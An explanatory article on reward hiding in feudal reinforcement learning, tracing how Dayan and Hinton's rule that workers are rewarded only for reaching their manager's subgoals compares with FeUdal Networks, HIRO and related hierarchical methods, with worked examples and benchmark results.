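# Reward hiding in feudal reinforcement learning: workers trained only on their manager's goals

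## What is reward hiding, and why was it proposed?

Feudal reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make long sequences of decisions by dividing the program into levels. An upper level, the manager, picks intermediate targets, and a lower level, the worker, takes the steps that lead to them. Both learn by trial and error, but the manager learns from success at the task itself, while the worker learns only from whether it reached its target. The worker's reward is the same whether the target was helpful or useless. Dayan and Hinton called this rule reward hiding in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the 1992 NIPS conference on neural information processing. They modelled their system on a feudal fiefdom, in which each lord has absolute power over the people directly below. The manager and the worker are parts of one program, and words like "order" and "obey" describe only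 which signals pass between them and which behaviour earns reward.

### The basics of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns what to do from rewards. At each step it observes the state of its environment (in a maze, the square it stands on) and takes an action, such as moving north. It then receives a new state and a number, the reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, points out that, unlike in learning from examples, nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run. The agent has to work out which of its choices were good from many rewards, such as a 7 or a −4.

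A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. The agent looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most methods discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts as about 0.73. Kaelbling and colleagues suggest reading γ as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or simply as a trick to keep an infinite sum finite.

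The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy has no need to look ahead: in every state it takes the action with the highest number. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values from experience. After each step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it makes the correction

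Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and α sets the size of the correction. The old estimate moves a little towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Learning with this rule is slow in long tasks. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of a hundred squares with a single reward at the far end. It must first reach the reward by chance, and then only the last step gains a positive value. On the next visit the step before that gains some value, and the information continues to spread back one square at a time. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2008) attributes the slow learning of "flat" methods, those without levels, to long paths, because information about future rewards has to travel back along them.

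Feudal methods also use a goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), which picks an action based on a goal as well as the state. In the same square of a maze, it can choose a step north under one goal and a step west under another. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of hierarchical methods, describes the goal as a label that selects one behaviour from a family with shared parameters. In a feudal hierarchy, the manager supplies this label, which is called the subgoal. The reward a worker gets for reaching the subgoal is the goal reward, and the reward the environment gives for the task itself is the task reward.

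### Two kinds of hiding

Dayan and Hinton allow the hierarchy to have many levels. Each middle level is a worker to the level above it and a manager to the level below. Only the lowest level acts in the world.

Under reward hiding, a manager must reward its worker for following orders, whether or not this helps the manager carry out the order it received from the level above. Only the manager is responsible for working out what is best at that higher level. Suppose a manager has to find an exit and sends its worker east, when the exit is actually south. The worker is rewarded if it goes east, even though the trip is useless, and gets nothing if it strays south and happens to reach the exit.

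Information hiding determines what each level can observe. A worker observes its own order but not the task its manager was given, and a manager does not observe the choices its worker made in carrying out an order. Managers also observe the world only in as much detail as their own choices require, so a manager that moves the agent between quarters of a maze does not need the agent's exact square. Dayan and Hinton make two exceptions, because a manager must have access to the conditions for fulfilling its orders and the approximate cost of fulfilling them.

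Reward hiding is a rule about the training signal, and a designer could adopt it without information hiding, or the reverse. A worker might see its manager's whole task and still earn reward only for the subgoal, or it might know nothing of that task and yet receive a share of the task reward. The two rules are easy to confuse. For example, Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long overview of the field, defines reward hiding by saying that only the top manager sees the environment's reward, which makes it sound like a rule about information.

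When reward hiding and information hiding are combined, the lower level keeps no record of what its orders were for. Neither rule achieves this alone. In a system like Dayan and Hinton's, a trained worker has a table of Q-values, one for each combination of location, order and action, and each estimates how long the order will take to carry out. Information hiding keeps the reason for the order out of the worker's inputs, and reward hiding keeps it from affecting the estimates. Without reward hiding, orders that usually served the manager well would have better values than those that usually did not, so the table would reflect a rough average of the manager's reasons. Without information hiding, the worker would receive the purpose as an input, although it would make no difference to the reward. With both rules in force, two managers that give the order "go east" for opposite reasons will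 produce the same worker, given the same experience. In practice, a faint trace of the manager's purpose remains, because the worker gets better at the orders it receives often, and the manager's goals determine how often it gives each one.

According to Dayan and Hinton, sub-managers need not "understand" their tasks at the start; they just maximise reward under whatever order is in force. In their account, an order has meaning for a component after training only in the way it changes that component's choices. They end the paper with a joke about the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who trained rats with rewards from outside. They say they have replaced the single schedule of rewards with a rat whose mind is "a hierarchy of little Skinners".

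### Why reward a worker for following a bad order?

The case for the rule rests mostly on what happens early in training, when no level is any good.

Early in training, the agent may never have completed the task, so the task reward has always been zero and gives it nothing to learn from. But a worker can be rewarded for meeting its manager's goals from the start. If the manager tells it to go to the next room, the worker will sometimes get there, and it can learn how to move between rooms from each success or failure. Dayan and Hinton conclude that low-level managers can become quite competent at low-level goals even if the system has never met the highest goal.

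The other reason is that reward hiding keeps the manager's mistakes out of the worker's training. An untrained manager gives mostly bad orders. If the worker's reward depended on the manager's success, a worker that carried out a bad order perfectly would get the same signal as one that botched it, and would struggle to learn to follow orders reliably. With reward hiding, the worker learns to go east when told to, and can already do so when the manager later learns where going east is useful.

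These arguments assume there is already a hierarchy. Dayan and Hinton say that having one should relieve several bottlenecks in flat learning: the unit of learning is a single tiny step, the task is not divided into smaller pieces, and exploration is uniform and slow. A manager that decides the reward must be in some other region can send the agent straight there without exploring everything on the way. They did not claim the general idea was new, and cite earlier discussions by Hinton in 1987 and Watkins in 1989. Satinder Singh had studied the converse arrangement, where a manager chooses which of several workers to put in charge. In Dayan and Hinton's experiments, only one worker is available at each level, so the manager chooses only the task.

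### The maze experiment

The test was a grid maze whose goal location the agent does not know at first. The paper illustrates the set-up with an 8 by 8 grid containing a U-shaped barrier. Level 0 treats the whole maze as one region. Level 1 cuts it into quarters, level 2 cuts each quarter into four blocks, and level 3 cuts each block into four single squares. Every region larger than a single square has a manager, which sets tasks and rewards for the regions directly inside it.

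Managers at the middle levels can give the level below five commands. Four are compass directions, for moving the agent into the neighbouring region on that side. The fifth, "search here" (written as an asterisk), is for staying in the current region and looking for the goal at a finer grain. A flat system does not need this command. The top level can only use "search here", because there is nowhere else to go, and the bottom level can only use the compass directions, because the agent cannot search inside a single square.

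So the agent is always acting at every level at once. If the agent is in one of the northern quarters and the level 0 manager's command is to go south, the quarter's manager uses its own Q-values to choose a command for the level below. In this experiment, Q-values estimate path lengths, so lower values are better. Here, the path leads to either of the two blocks just across the southern border. The chosen command becomes part of the state that the next level uses to make its choice, and the chain ends in a single step by the agent. Each level chooses partly at random, with better-looking options more probable.

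A step inside a block changes the state only at the finest level, while a step across the border of a quarter changes it at every level from 1 down. A level updates its Q-values only if its state has changed and all the levels below it did as they were ordered. If a quarter's manager ordered the agent east and it left to the south, that manager learns nothing from the event. Dayan and Hinton write that higher managers should learn only from "the fruits of the honest labour of sub-managers". This rule protects a manager's training from its worker's mistakes, much as reward hiding protects the worker when the manager is wrong. It also determines the order of learning. Early on, the lower levels seldom obey, so the upper ones seldom update, and Dayan and Hinton observed that the system at first learned entirely from the bottom up. Later the top levels, which have far fewer states, found the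 right commands, and learning began to proceed from the top down as well.

This scheme can get stuck. Control returns to a manager only when the state changes at the manager's own level, and a worker that searches a region as instructed never causes that change if the goal isn't there. In the copy of the paper on Hinton's web page, Dayan and Hinton add that the system needs a time-out for cases in which a lower manager has to attempt something impossible, "such as searching for the goal in the wrong region". The published version lacks this sentence.

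Dayan and Hinton compared the feudal system with standard one-step Q-learning in a similar maze of 32 by 32 squares. After a given number of training iterations, up to 500, they started the agent from every possible location and averaged the number of steps it took to reach the goal.

The feudal system at first learned more slowly than flat Q-learning. Many of its low-level actions were wasted because they did not carry out what the higher levels had ordered, and it had to learn not to try impossible moves or search in hopeless places. Later it overtook flat Q-learning and became much faster at learning to reach the goal. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to exploration, because once a high level settles on a part of the maze, it can order large-scale moves that take the agent there. In mazes of different sizes, the feudal system took the lead after fewer iterations as the task grew more complex.

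They then moved the goal. The pattern was similar, with the feudal system ahead once it had learned, "slowly" by their own account, not to search in the original place. The design explains both the advantage and the delay. Q-values for the compass commands record how to get from one region to another, so they stay correct wherever the goal is. "Search here" is the only command whose success depends on the goal's position, so it is the only one under which the lower levels learn that position. When the goal moves, the system can still use everything it has learned about getting around, but the lower levels keep searching the old spot for as long as they receive the search command.

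This evidence is modest. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters, so "care is necessary in interpreting the results". They report averages over starting locations but not the spread across repeated runs. The maze also suits the method, because a grid divides naturally into nested squares. They concede that the system would not perform very well if the high-level regions did not cover contiguous areas.

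### The costs

The first drawback of reward hiding is that a worker has to learn to satisfy every subtask its manager might set, "whether or not those sub-tasks are appropriate", which Dayan and Hinton call very inefficient for some tasks. Their trained system could travel between quarters of the maze in directions that no route to the current goal required. They also count this as a strength, because the extra knowledge makes exploration efficient. Whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the agent will ever need the other routes, and they recommend the method mainly for environments where the tasks can change.

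The division into regions also distorts behaviour. After training on the small maze, most of the learned moves were correct, but some to the right of the barrier were not. In one square, the system went north although south was better. Commands that refer to whole regions cannot always express the best path, so a worker that obeys them will sometimes take a worse one.

Dietterich gives a cleaner example of the same trade-off. A robot must leave a room that has two doors, and the better door depends on where in the next room it is going. If the subtask is just "leave the room", with both doors equally good, the robot learns one way of leaving that it can reuse for both destinations, though it is not the best for either. If the subtask took account of the destination, the robot could do better, but it could no longer learn the subtask once and apply it everywhere. In Dietterich's terms, a local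 reward is a barrier that stops information about value from passing between a subtask and its surroundings. Dietterich thought the barrier worthwhile and used local rewards in a rival method, MAXQ, too. MAXQ performed better than the feudal system on Dayan and Hinton's own maze task, which Dietterich attributes to how the two methods use value estimates, not to their rewards. Each feudal level decides using only its own Q-values, whereas MAXQ adds in the lower levels' estimates for their parts of the task.

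Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that information hiding also has a drawback, because a worker that knew the task set one level higher up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But they argue that there is no natural point at which to stop sharing this information. In the 8 by 8 maze, the manager of a four-square block needs 80 Q-values (four squares × five possible commands from above × four moves). If it also had to take into account which of five commands its own manager was under, it would need 400. If workers in a tall hierarchy knew the commands at every level above them, each would face a problem as large as the original one, which the hierarchy was meant to avoid.

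The objection Dayan and Hinton take most seriously is that the upper levels' coarse view of the state can make a task insoluble. Q-learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state holds everything relevant to what happens next, and coarse states can violate this assumption. For example, if a wall runs down the middle of one quarter of the maze, the agent might be able to leave to the east from one side of the wall but not from the other. The manager sees only that the agent is in that quarter, so the same order sometimes works and sometimes fails, and the manager can't learn to predict which will happen. Dayan and Hinton proposed combining their system with one by Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson that detects such cases and switches to a finer grid, but they did not try it.

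It was also unclear whether such a system would converge, because the manager's environment includes the worker and so keeps changing as the worker improves. Dietterich held that the feudal algorithm "does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy". Later theoretical results are more favourable to the general design. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) explains in plain language a proof by Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos that Q-learning reaches the correct solution at both levels of a two-level hierarchy. They show that the manager's problem changes smoothly as the worker's policy changes, and that Q-learning still converges in a changing environment if the environment itself converges. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *An ODE method approach for proving convergence and stability of Q-learning*, present a similar theorem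 for their own feudal scheme. However, each level's solution is correct only for the problem that level faces, and the worker's problem is to obey the manager. Murphy notes that a hierarchy trained on local goals may still end up worse than the best flat policy, and that some skills, such as driving in a circle, do not consist of reaching a goal state.

### Jameson's pole

The maze experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from reward hiding, because flat Q-learning has no hierarchy at all. A better test would keep the two levels and change only what the lower one is rewarded for. Jameson had already done something close to this, in work that Dayan and Hinton cite as an independent 1992 study with some similarities to their own. *Reinforcement Control with Hierarchical Backpropagated Adaptive Critics* (Jameson, 2015), a manuscript dated March 1990, describes a two-level controller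 for a standard problem in which a cart must keep a hinged pole upright while staying away from the ends of its track.

The problem has two time scales, because the pole needs frequent small corrections while the cart drifts slowly according to the pole's average lean. Jameson's high level therefore issues a "plan", a single number that sets the angle at which the pole should lean. Each plan stayed in force for a goal period of 40 low-level steps. The high level learned from the external signal, which measured how far the pole and cart were from their central positions. The low level had its own penalty, (Y − θ)², the squared difference between the planned angle Y and the actual angle θ. A low level that exactly follows a bad plan therefore has no penalty, which makes this a form of reward hiding, although it was not called that.

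At 50 corrections a second, a single-level controller stabilised the system in 6 of 30 experiments. A two-level controller did so in 9 of 10 with a similar amount of training, about 300,000 steps compared with 360,000 for the single-level one. Jameson trained the low level first, on random plans, and froze it before the high level began to learn. The low level's skill proved useful even though the plans it practised on had no purpose, which makes the result a clear example of Dayan and Hinton's argument about early learning.

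Jameson then gave the low level the same external signal as the high level. Eventually, the plans generally stopped noticeably affecting what the low level did. Since they played no part in its reward, they "became disturbances to be rejected". To restore the high level's influence, Jameson added a training term that forced the low level's predictions of future reward to depend on the plan. With this term, 5 of 15 experiments reached a solution. The low level now responded to the plans, though not always in a way the high level could use. Dayan and Hinton report that both of Jameson's systems learned "very effectively" to balance the pole, which overstates how well the shared-reward version did.

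Jameson's evidence comes from one small control problem, and the finding about ignored plans is a general remark, not supported by a table of runs. The successful version also relied on Jameson knowing in advance that the high level should command the pole's angle. Even so, the work suggests that a worker that can earn the task reward directly may learn to do without its manager, which is a reason for reward hiding that Dayan and Hinton do not spell out.

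Later designs differ in how much of the task reward they hide from workers. HIRO (2018) trains its worker on goal reward alone. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which takes its name from Dayan and Hinton's paper, describes "a softer approach" in which the worker also receives the task reward. *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which Dayan co-authored, also relaxes the rule. Its managers still define their workers' rewards, but the workers may also experience immediate rewards and costs of their own.

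## What is the worker paid for in FeUdal Networks and HIRO?

The worker in FeUdal Networks receives the task reward along with its manager, but HIRO's worker does not. Both systems use neural networks instead of Dayan and Hinton's tables of Q-values, so they can handle inputs such as a game screen or a robot's joint angles. Both have two levels, and the manager has to learn which subgoals are worth setting because no designer has divided the world into quarters for it.

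### From a game screen to an action

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, from DeepMind, describes an agent that plays Atari games from screen images. A perception module, much the same convolutional network that earlier Atari agents used, condenses each image into 256 numbers, which both the manager and the worker take as input. This departs from Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, because the manager receives the same information as the worker and works at a coarser resolution only in time.

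The manager feeds the 256 numbers through one more layer to produce its own description of the situation, a list of numbers written s. The network learns this description in training, so the numbers might track the player's position or some mixture of features that has no name. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, then turns s into a goal g. The goal is an arrow of length 1 in the same space as s. It gives the direction in which s should change over the next c steps, where c is 10.

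FeUdal Networks uses directions rather than destinations as goals because a worker can shift the situation in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point, and because the same direction can be useful in many places. The paper examines the effect of these goals in Seaquest, a submarine game, by recording the manager's goals during play and feeding one to the worker for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different parts of the sea, and one made it swim up for air.

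The manager's memory is designed to change slowly. It has ten groups of units and updates one group per step, so each group changes only every tenth step. The agent failed badly when an ordinary recurrent network replaced this memory. The manager still issues a new goal at every step, but the worker acts on the sum of the last ten goals, so its instruction changes gradually, whereas Jameson's plans changed all at once.

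A projection, φ, compresses the summed goals into a list w of 16 numbers. The worker's own recurrent network receives the perception module's output, but not the goals, and produces 16 numbers for each available action. The agent scores each action by multiplying its 16 numbers by the corresponding numbers in w and adding the products. A softmax function converts the scores into action probabilities.

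Suppose there are only two actions, left and right, with scores of 2 and −2. The softmax gives left a probability of 98%. If the manager reverses its goals, every number in w changes sign and the two scores swap, so the worker now moves right with a probability of 98% on the same screen.

The projection φ is linear and has no bias, so it adds no constant to the weighted sum of its inputs. A bias would let φ learn to output the same w whatever the goals were, and the worker could then choose its actions from the screen alone. Because φ has no bias, its only possible constant output is zero, which gives every action the same score and makes the worker act at random.

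This precaution makes sense for a worker that also earns the task reward, since Jameson's low level came to ignore its plans under a shared reward. FeUdal Networks builds the manager's influence into the architecture, but a manager that always issued the same goal would still leave the worker free to act from the screen alone. And although different goals must lead to different behaviour, only the goal reward makes that behaviour move s in the direction of the goal.

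### How the manager learns

An obvious way to train such an agent is to treat it as one large network and adjust every part of it, the manager included, to make rewarding actions more likely. The DeepMind team decided against this because the goals would then be internal signals with no meaning of their own. They did test a version with the same architecture, no goal reward and a manager that learned through the worker's actions, and it performed significantly worse. In the standard design, no training signal passes from the worker to the manager. The manager learns from the task reward, by the rule

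∇g(t) = A(t) · ∇ cos( s(t+c) − s(t), g(t) )

The difference s(t+c) − s(t) is the change in the manager's description over c steps. The cosine measures how closely the direction of this change matches the goal. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The advantage, A(t), is the discounted task reward the agent went on to collect minus the amount the manager had predicted. The rule turns the goal towards the direction in which the agent went if the reward was higher than predicted, and away from it if the reward was lower.

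This rule doesn't include the worker's actions, so this manager, unlike Dayan and Hinton's, also learns when the worker disobeys. If the goal pointed east but the worker drifted north and the score went up, the manager's goal will point a little further north the next time a similar situation comes up.

The rule depends on the assumption that the worker's actual directions of movement scatter around the goal with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the cosine (a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve for directions). The policy gradient, the usual method for adjusting a policy, multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of what happened. Here that logarithm is the cosine plus a constant that drops out, which gives the rule above. The manager's training is therefore sound only to the extent that the worker tends to go where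 the goals point. FeUdal Networks argues that the goal reward will make this approximately true over time.

The rule treats s as fixed and adjusts only g, which prevents a trivial solution. Otherwise, the network could learn to represent every situation so that all movement lines up with the current goal, and the cosine would be high whatever the agent did.

### The worker's two rewards

At every step, the worker's goal reward looks back over the last c goals and checks how well the agent has followed each of them since the manager issued it:

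goal reward = (1/c) · [ cos( s(t) − s(t−1), g(t−1) ) + … + cos( s(t) − s(t−c), g(t−c) ) ]

Suppose c = 2 and the description s is just two map coordinates. The manager first pointed north and then east, and the agent took one step north and then one step east. The latest step matches the latest goal exactly, so the cosine is 1. The movement over both steps runs north-east, 45 degrees off the earlier goal, so the cosine is 0.71. The goal reward is the average of the two, about 0.85. A tiny movement in the right direction counts for as much as a large one.

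The standard worker does not learn from this reward alone. It maximises

R + α · R(goal)

where R is the discounted sum of task rewards, R(goal) is the discounted sum of goal rewards, and α sets the weight of the second. The manager's goals therefore shape the worker's behaviour without having sole control over it. If a worker can gain enough task reward by ignoring a goal, the formula favours ignoring it. Under reward hiding, ignoring a goal would earn the worker nothing. The team tested a worker trained on goal reward alone only as an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes.

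FeUdal Networks does not fix α at a single value. For each method in its comparisons, the team ran 100 experiments with randomly chosen settings, drawing α from between 0 and 1, and plotted the average of the five best agents. Even when α is below 1, the goal reward can outweigh the task reward because it can arrive much more often. The team limited the task reward in Atari games to between −1 and 1 per step, and many steps bring none, while the goal reward can reach 1 at every step. In most of the Atari games the worker's discount factor was 0.95, so following goals perfectly from now on is worth up to α/(1 − 0.95), or 20α. With α at 0.5 that is 10, ten times the largest task reward the worker could get on the next step. This is an upper limit, but it shows that in a game with rare rewards the worker's training may consist almost entirely of following goals, even though the formula includes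 the task reward.

Montezuma's Revenge is one such game. It is full of lethal traps, and the player gets no points before picking up a key. The worker had a discount factor of 0.99 and the manager 0.999, so the manager took much later rewards into account. The agent solved the first room within 200 million observations and eventually scored up to 2,600 points. A single-level recurrent network with about as many parameters took more than 300 million observations to solve the same room, then made no further progress until about 900 million. Two of the manager's learned subgoals roughly matched places that earlier researchers had picked by hand, a ladder and the key.

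Among the other Atari games, FeUdal Networks did much better than the single-level network on Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar and Frostbite, but worse on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. The DeepMind team attributes the Seaquest and Breakout results to the games themselves, in which planning far ahead seems to matter little and an agent does better by going for immediate rewards.

FeUdal Networks also included the task reward in every agent's observation when it tested memory on four levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. In one level, the agent starts in a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of each arm. One object is worth 1 point and the other is worth −1, and which is which changes from one episode to the next. After collecting an object, the agent returns to the start, with the objects back in place, and should go to the good one as often as it can before time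 runs out. To do this, it needs to know what the last object was worth. In these experiments the worker learned from the task reward and could also react to it within an episode, so neither reward hiding nor information hiding applied.

### HIRO's goal reward

In FeUdal Networks, the coordinates that define the goal reward keep changing while the network learns them. Early in training, the instruction "move s in this direction" therefore means very little, but the worker still earns reward for following it. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) avoided this in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* by stating goals in the raw coordinates of the environment. They developed their method, HIRO (hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction), at Google Brain and tested it on a simulated four-legged robot called the ant.

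Every c steps, HIRO's manager outputs a subgoal g, a desired change in the ant's position, orientation and limb angles. If the ant is in state s, the worker should bring it close to s + g. Suppose the worker's next action takes the ant to state s′. Two formulas then apply:

goal reward = −‖s + g − s′‖

next subgoal = h(s, g, s′) = s + g − s′

The double bars stand for length, so the goal reward is minus the remaining distance between the ant and its target. The second formula is the goal transition. Subgoals are relative to the ant's current state, so to keep the target in place, each one has to shrink or turn as the ant moves.

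In a simplified example, the state is just the ant's position on the floor. The ant starts at (0, 0) with the subgoal (4, 0), which means four units to the east. The worker moves it to (1, 0). Then s + g − s′ is (0, 0) + (4, 0) − (1, 0) = (3, 0), which has length 3, so the worker's reward is −3. Its subgoal for the next step is (3, 0), which still refers to the same spot on the floor. The reward would have been −4 if the ant had stayed put and −5 if it had moved one unit west. The calculation doesn't include any task reward. In one of the test tasks, the ant loses a point for touching a bomb. A bomb at (1, 0) would have reduced the manager's reward by one point, but the worker's reward would still have been −3.

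Unlike the cosine reward, HIRO's reward depends on distance. A step of 0.1 units east would earn −3.9, while the cosine formula would give both steps the maximum of 1. In practice, floor position also contributes most to HIRO's goal reward when the subgoal is far away, because the manager can set a shift of up to 10 units along each floor axis but only 0.5 in height and 1 in torso orientation.

The two levels learn from separate records. For each goal period, the manager's record contains the starting state, the subgoal, the sum of the task rewards over the c steps, and the final state. For each step, the worker's record contains the state, the subgoal, the action, the goal reward, the next state and the next subgoal, but not the task reward. Both levels use TD3, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions that can reuse old experience, although the manager's old records need relabelling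 as the worker changes.

The worker's records also leave out the manager's changes of subgoal. The next subgoal in each record comes from the goal transition, even on the last step before the manager picks a new one. The worker's Q-values therefore estimate how well it will do if the current subgoal stays in force indefinitely, so it learns nothing about the value of ending up in a good position for the manager's next subgoal.

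However, HIRO does not use information hiding. Nachum and colleagues describe a worker that observes the state, which in their navigation tasks includes the target's coordinates. The worker gets no reward for approaching the target.

HIRO's Ant Maze task shows why hiding the task reward from the worker can help. The ant starts at (0, 0) in a U-shaped corridor and, in the evaluation, has to reach (0, 16) at the other end. It must go 16 units east, 16 north and 16 back west. The task reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the target. That distance is 16 at the start, 16.03 after one unit east and 22.6 at the first corner, so the task reward falls with every step on the first leg of the only possible route. The manager has to learn that going east leads to higher task reward later. The worker never receives the task reward, and its own reward rises with each step towards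 its subgoal in the east. If it also received the task reward, it would be rewarded for moving towards the wall between it and the target.

### The ant benchmark

Nachum and colleagues used four tasks, each with episodes of 500 steps. In Ant Gather, the ant gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point for each bomb it hits. Ant Maze is the corridor task. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and the target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into a position that bars the way, so it has to go round to the left and push the block aside. In Ant Fall, the ant must push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. In the last three tasks, the ant succeeds if it is within 5 units of the target on the final step.

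The results are for the best policy each method found within 10 million steps, averaged over 10 training runs with different random seeds. HIRO scored 3.02 points on Ant Gather and had success rates of 0.99 on Ant Maze, 0.92 on Ant Push and 0.66 on Ant Fall. A single policy without levels made almost no progress.

The comparison with FeUdal Networks needs more care because its official code was not available. Nachum and colleagues instead rebuilt its main design choices inside their own system and tested three of them, first separately and then together.

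| Version | Ant Gather (points) | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Goals in a learned representation | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine goal reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Approximation of the FeUdal manager's update rule | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learned representation hurt performance the most. Nachum and colleagues conclude that raw-state goals help because they give the worker a strong training signal from the start, before it can reach any goal and before the task reward has taught the manager anything. This is Dayan and Hinton's argument about early learning, with the added requirement that goals be meaningful from the start of training. This advantage may not carry over to Atari games, where two screens can differ in many pixels and still show much the same situation. The ant's coordinates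 make good targets because similar coordinates mean that the ant is in nearly the same position.

The bottom row is also not a fair test of FeUdal Networks as a whole. Nachum and colleagues left out the slow memory, saying that their tasks don't require the agent to remember anything it can't currently observe. Their list of four components of the original design also omits the worker's share of the task reward. Judging by their description, the rebuilt workers received none of the task reward, just like HIRO's. The benchmark shows that HIRO's form of goal reward suited these tasks better than the alternatives, but it cannot show whether hiding the task reward helped.

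The HIRO researchers also tried the opposite extreme, a lower level that learns only from the task reward. They adapted the option-critic architecture, which has this two-level design, but could not get reasonable performance from any version. They thought the reward was the likely cause, because it is hard to learn to walk from a signal that measures only success at the whole task, but they did not test this explanation separately.

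In another experiment, Nachum and colleagues trained the worker first, as Jameson had done. They gave it 2 million steps of practice on random goals, then froze it while the manager learned. This version beat standard HIRO on Ant Gather, where the ant needs much the same skills everywhere. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where practice on random goals had taught the ant to walk but seemingly not to push a block into a chasm. Nachum and colleagues attribute the worse results to these tasks needing different movements at different stages.

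Nachum and colleagues probably mislabelled the spread around their averages in the original results. They call it the standard error, but they report 0.16 ± 0.33 for the cosine version on Ant Maze. The standard error of ten success rates cannot be larger than their average, because no rate can be below zero. The figures are more likely to be standard deviations, which would make the averages more precise than the label implies.

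These results are from 2018, and recent reruns of HIRO have scored far lower. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, ran their own implementation for 10 million steps with five seeds. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on Ant Fall and never on Ant Push. Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, trained HIRO for 5 million steps, also with five seeds, and report success rates of 0.790 on Ant Maze, 0.134 on Ant Push and 0.059 on Ant Fall. The standard error on Ant Fall is also 0.059, which is possible only if one run succeeded about 30% of the time and the other four never did.

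The gap between the 2018 HIRO figures and the later reruns probably has a lot to do with differences in set-up, so it would be hasty to conclude that the 2018 figures were wrong. Liu and Jing's version does not exactly reproduce the original software. Srivastava and Jerath trained for half as long and describe the task reward as typically sparse, while the original reward gave the distance to the target at every step. The 2018 figures are also higher because they come from the best policy in each run. Both 2026 papers introduce new methods that beat their own HIRO reruns on Ant Fall, but the new methods' success rates of 32.8% and 37.4% are still well below the original 66%. A HIRO score is only comparable with others from the same paper.

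### Who receives which reward

Three related methods also train the worker without the task reward. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which can have more than two levels. Each level gets −1 for every action until it reaches its own goal, and then 0. The top level's goal comes from the task, and every other level's goal comes from the level above. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) introduced HRAC, which keeps HIRO's division of rewards and steers the manager towards subgoals within reach. Srivastava and Jerath's new method keeps the same division. It adds a term to the manager's reward but still rewards the worker only for getting close to its subgoal.

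| Design | Who receives the task reward | Who receives goal reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal reinforcement learning | Top manager only | Every level below the top | Dayan and Hinton |
| FeUdal Networks | Manager and worker | Worker | *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* |
| HIRO | Manager only | Worker | Nachum and colleagues |
| HAC | Top level only, as −1 per action until it reaches the task's goal | Every level below the top, in the same form | Levy and colleagues |
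| HRAC | Manager only | Worker | Zhang and colleagues |

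## What does the worker do with a goal that serves no purpose?

A worker trained only on goal reward (a "blind" worker) carries out a useless subgoal the same way as a useful one, because nothing in its training distinguishes the two. HIRO's worker is blind, but the standard worker in FeUdal Networks is not. This complicates the evidence, because the most direct experiment on useless goals used FeUdal Networks.

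### Why changing the task leaves the worker unchanged

Training adjusts a blind worker's policy to maximise

J = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the average over many attempts and each r is the goal reward for one step. The goal reward depends on the state, the subgoal and the next state, but not on the task reward. Suppose a designer doubles the task reward, reverses its sign or moves the exit of the maze. If the manager goes on sending the same subgoals, and the environment still responds to actions as before, every policy has the same J as it had under the old task. The best policy is therefore also the same.

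Carvalho, Melo and Santos, in *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies*, describe the two levels as separate decision problems. The task reward appears only in the manager's problem, as the expected sum of task rewards until the current subgoal expires. The worker has the environment's original actions and transitions but its own reward function, which should not depend on the manager's long-term plan.

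Their example is an ant in a 7 by 7 maze with its exit in the south-west corner. The wind blows in a random direction at each step, and the ant can only stand still or let the wind carry it. The manager orders a compass direction. The worker gets 1 point for moving that way, −1 for moving the opposite way and 0 for staying put. Suppose the wind is blowing east. If the manager correctly orders the ant west, the best the worker can do is stand still, for a reward of 0. If the manager mistakenly orders it east, the worker can get a higher reward of 1 by letting the wind carry it further from the exit.

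In this formal version, each order is a separate problem for the worker. If the worker had a table of Q-values and unlimited practice, its best policy would not depend on which orders the manager prefers. In practice, a new task reward can still affect the worker indirectly by changing which orders it practises, so the argument holds the subgoals fixed.

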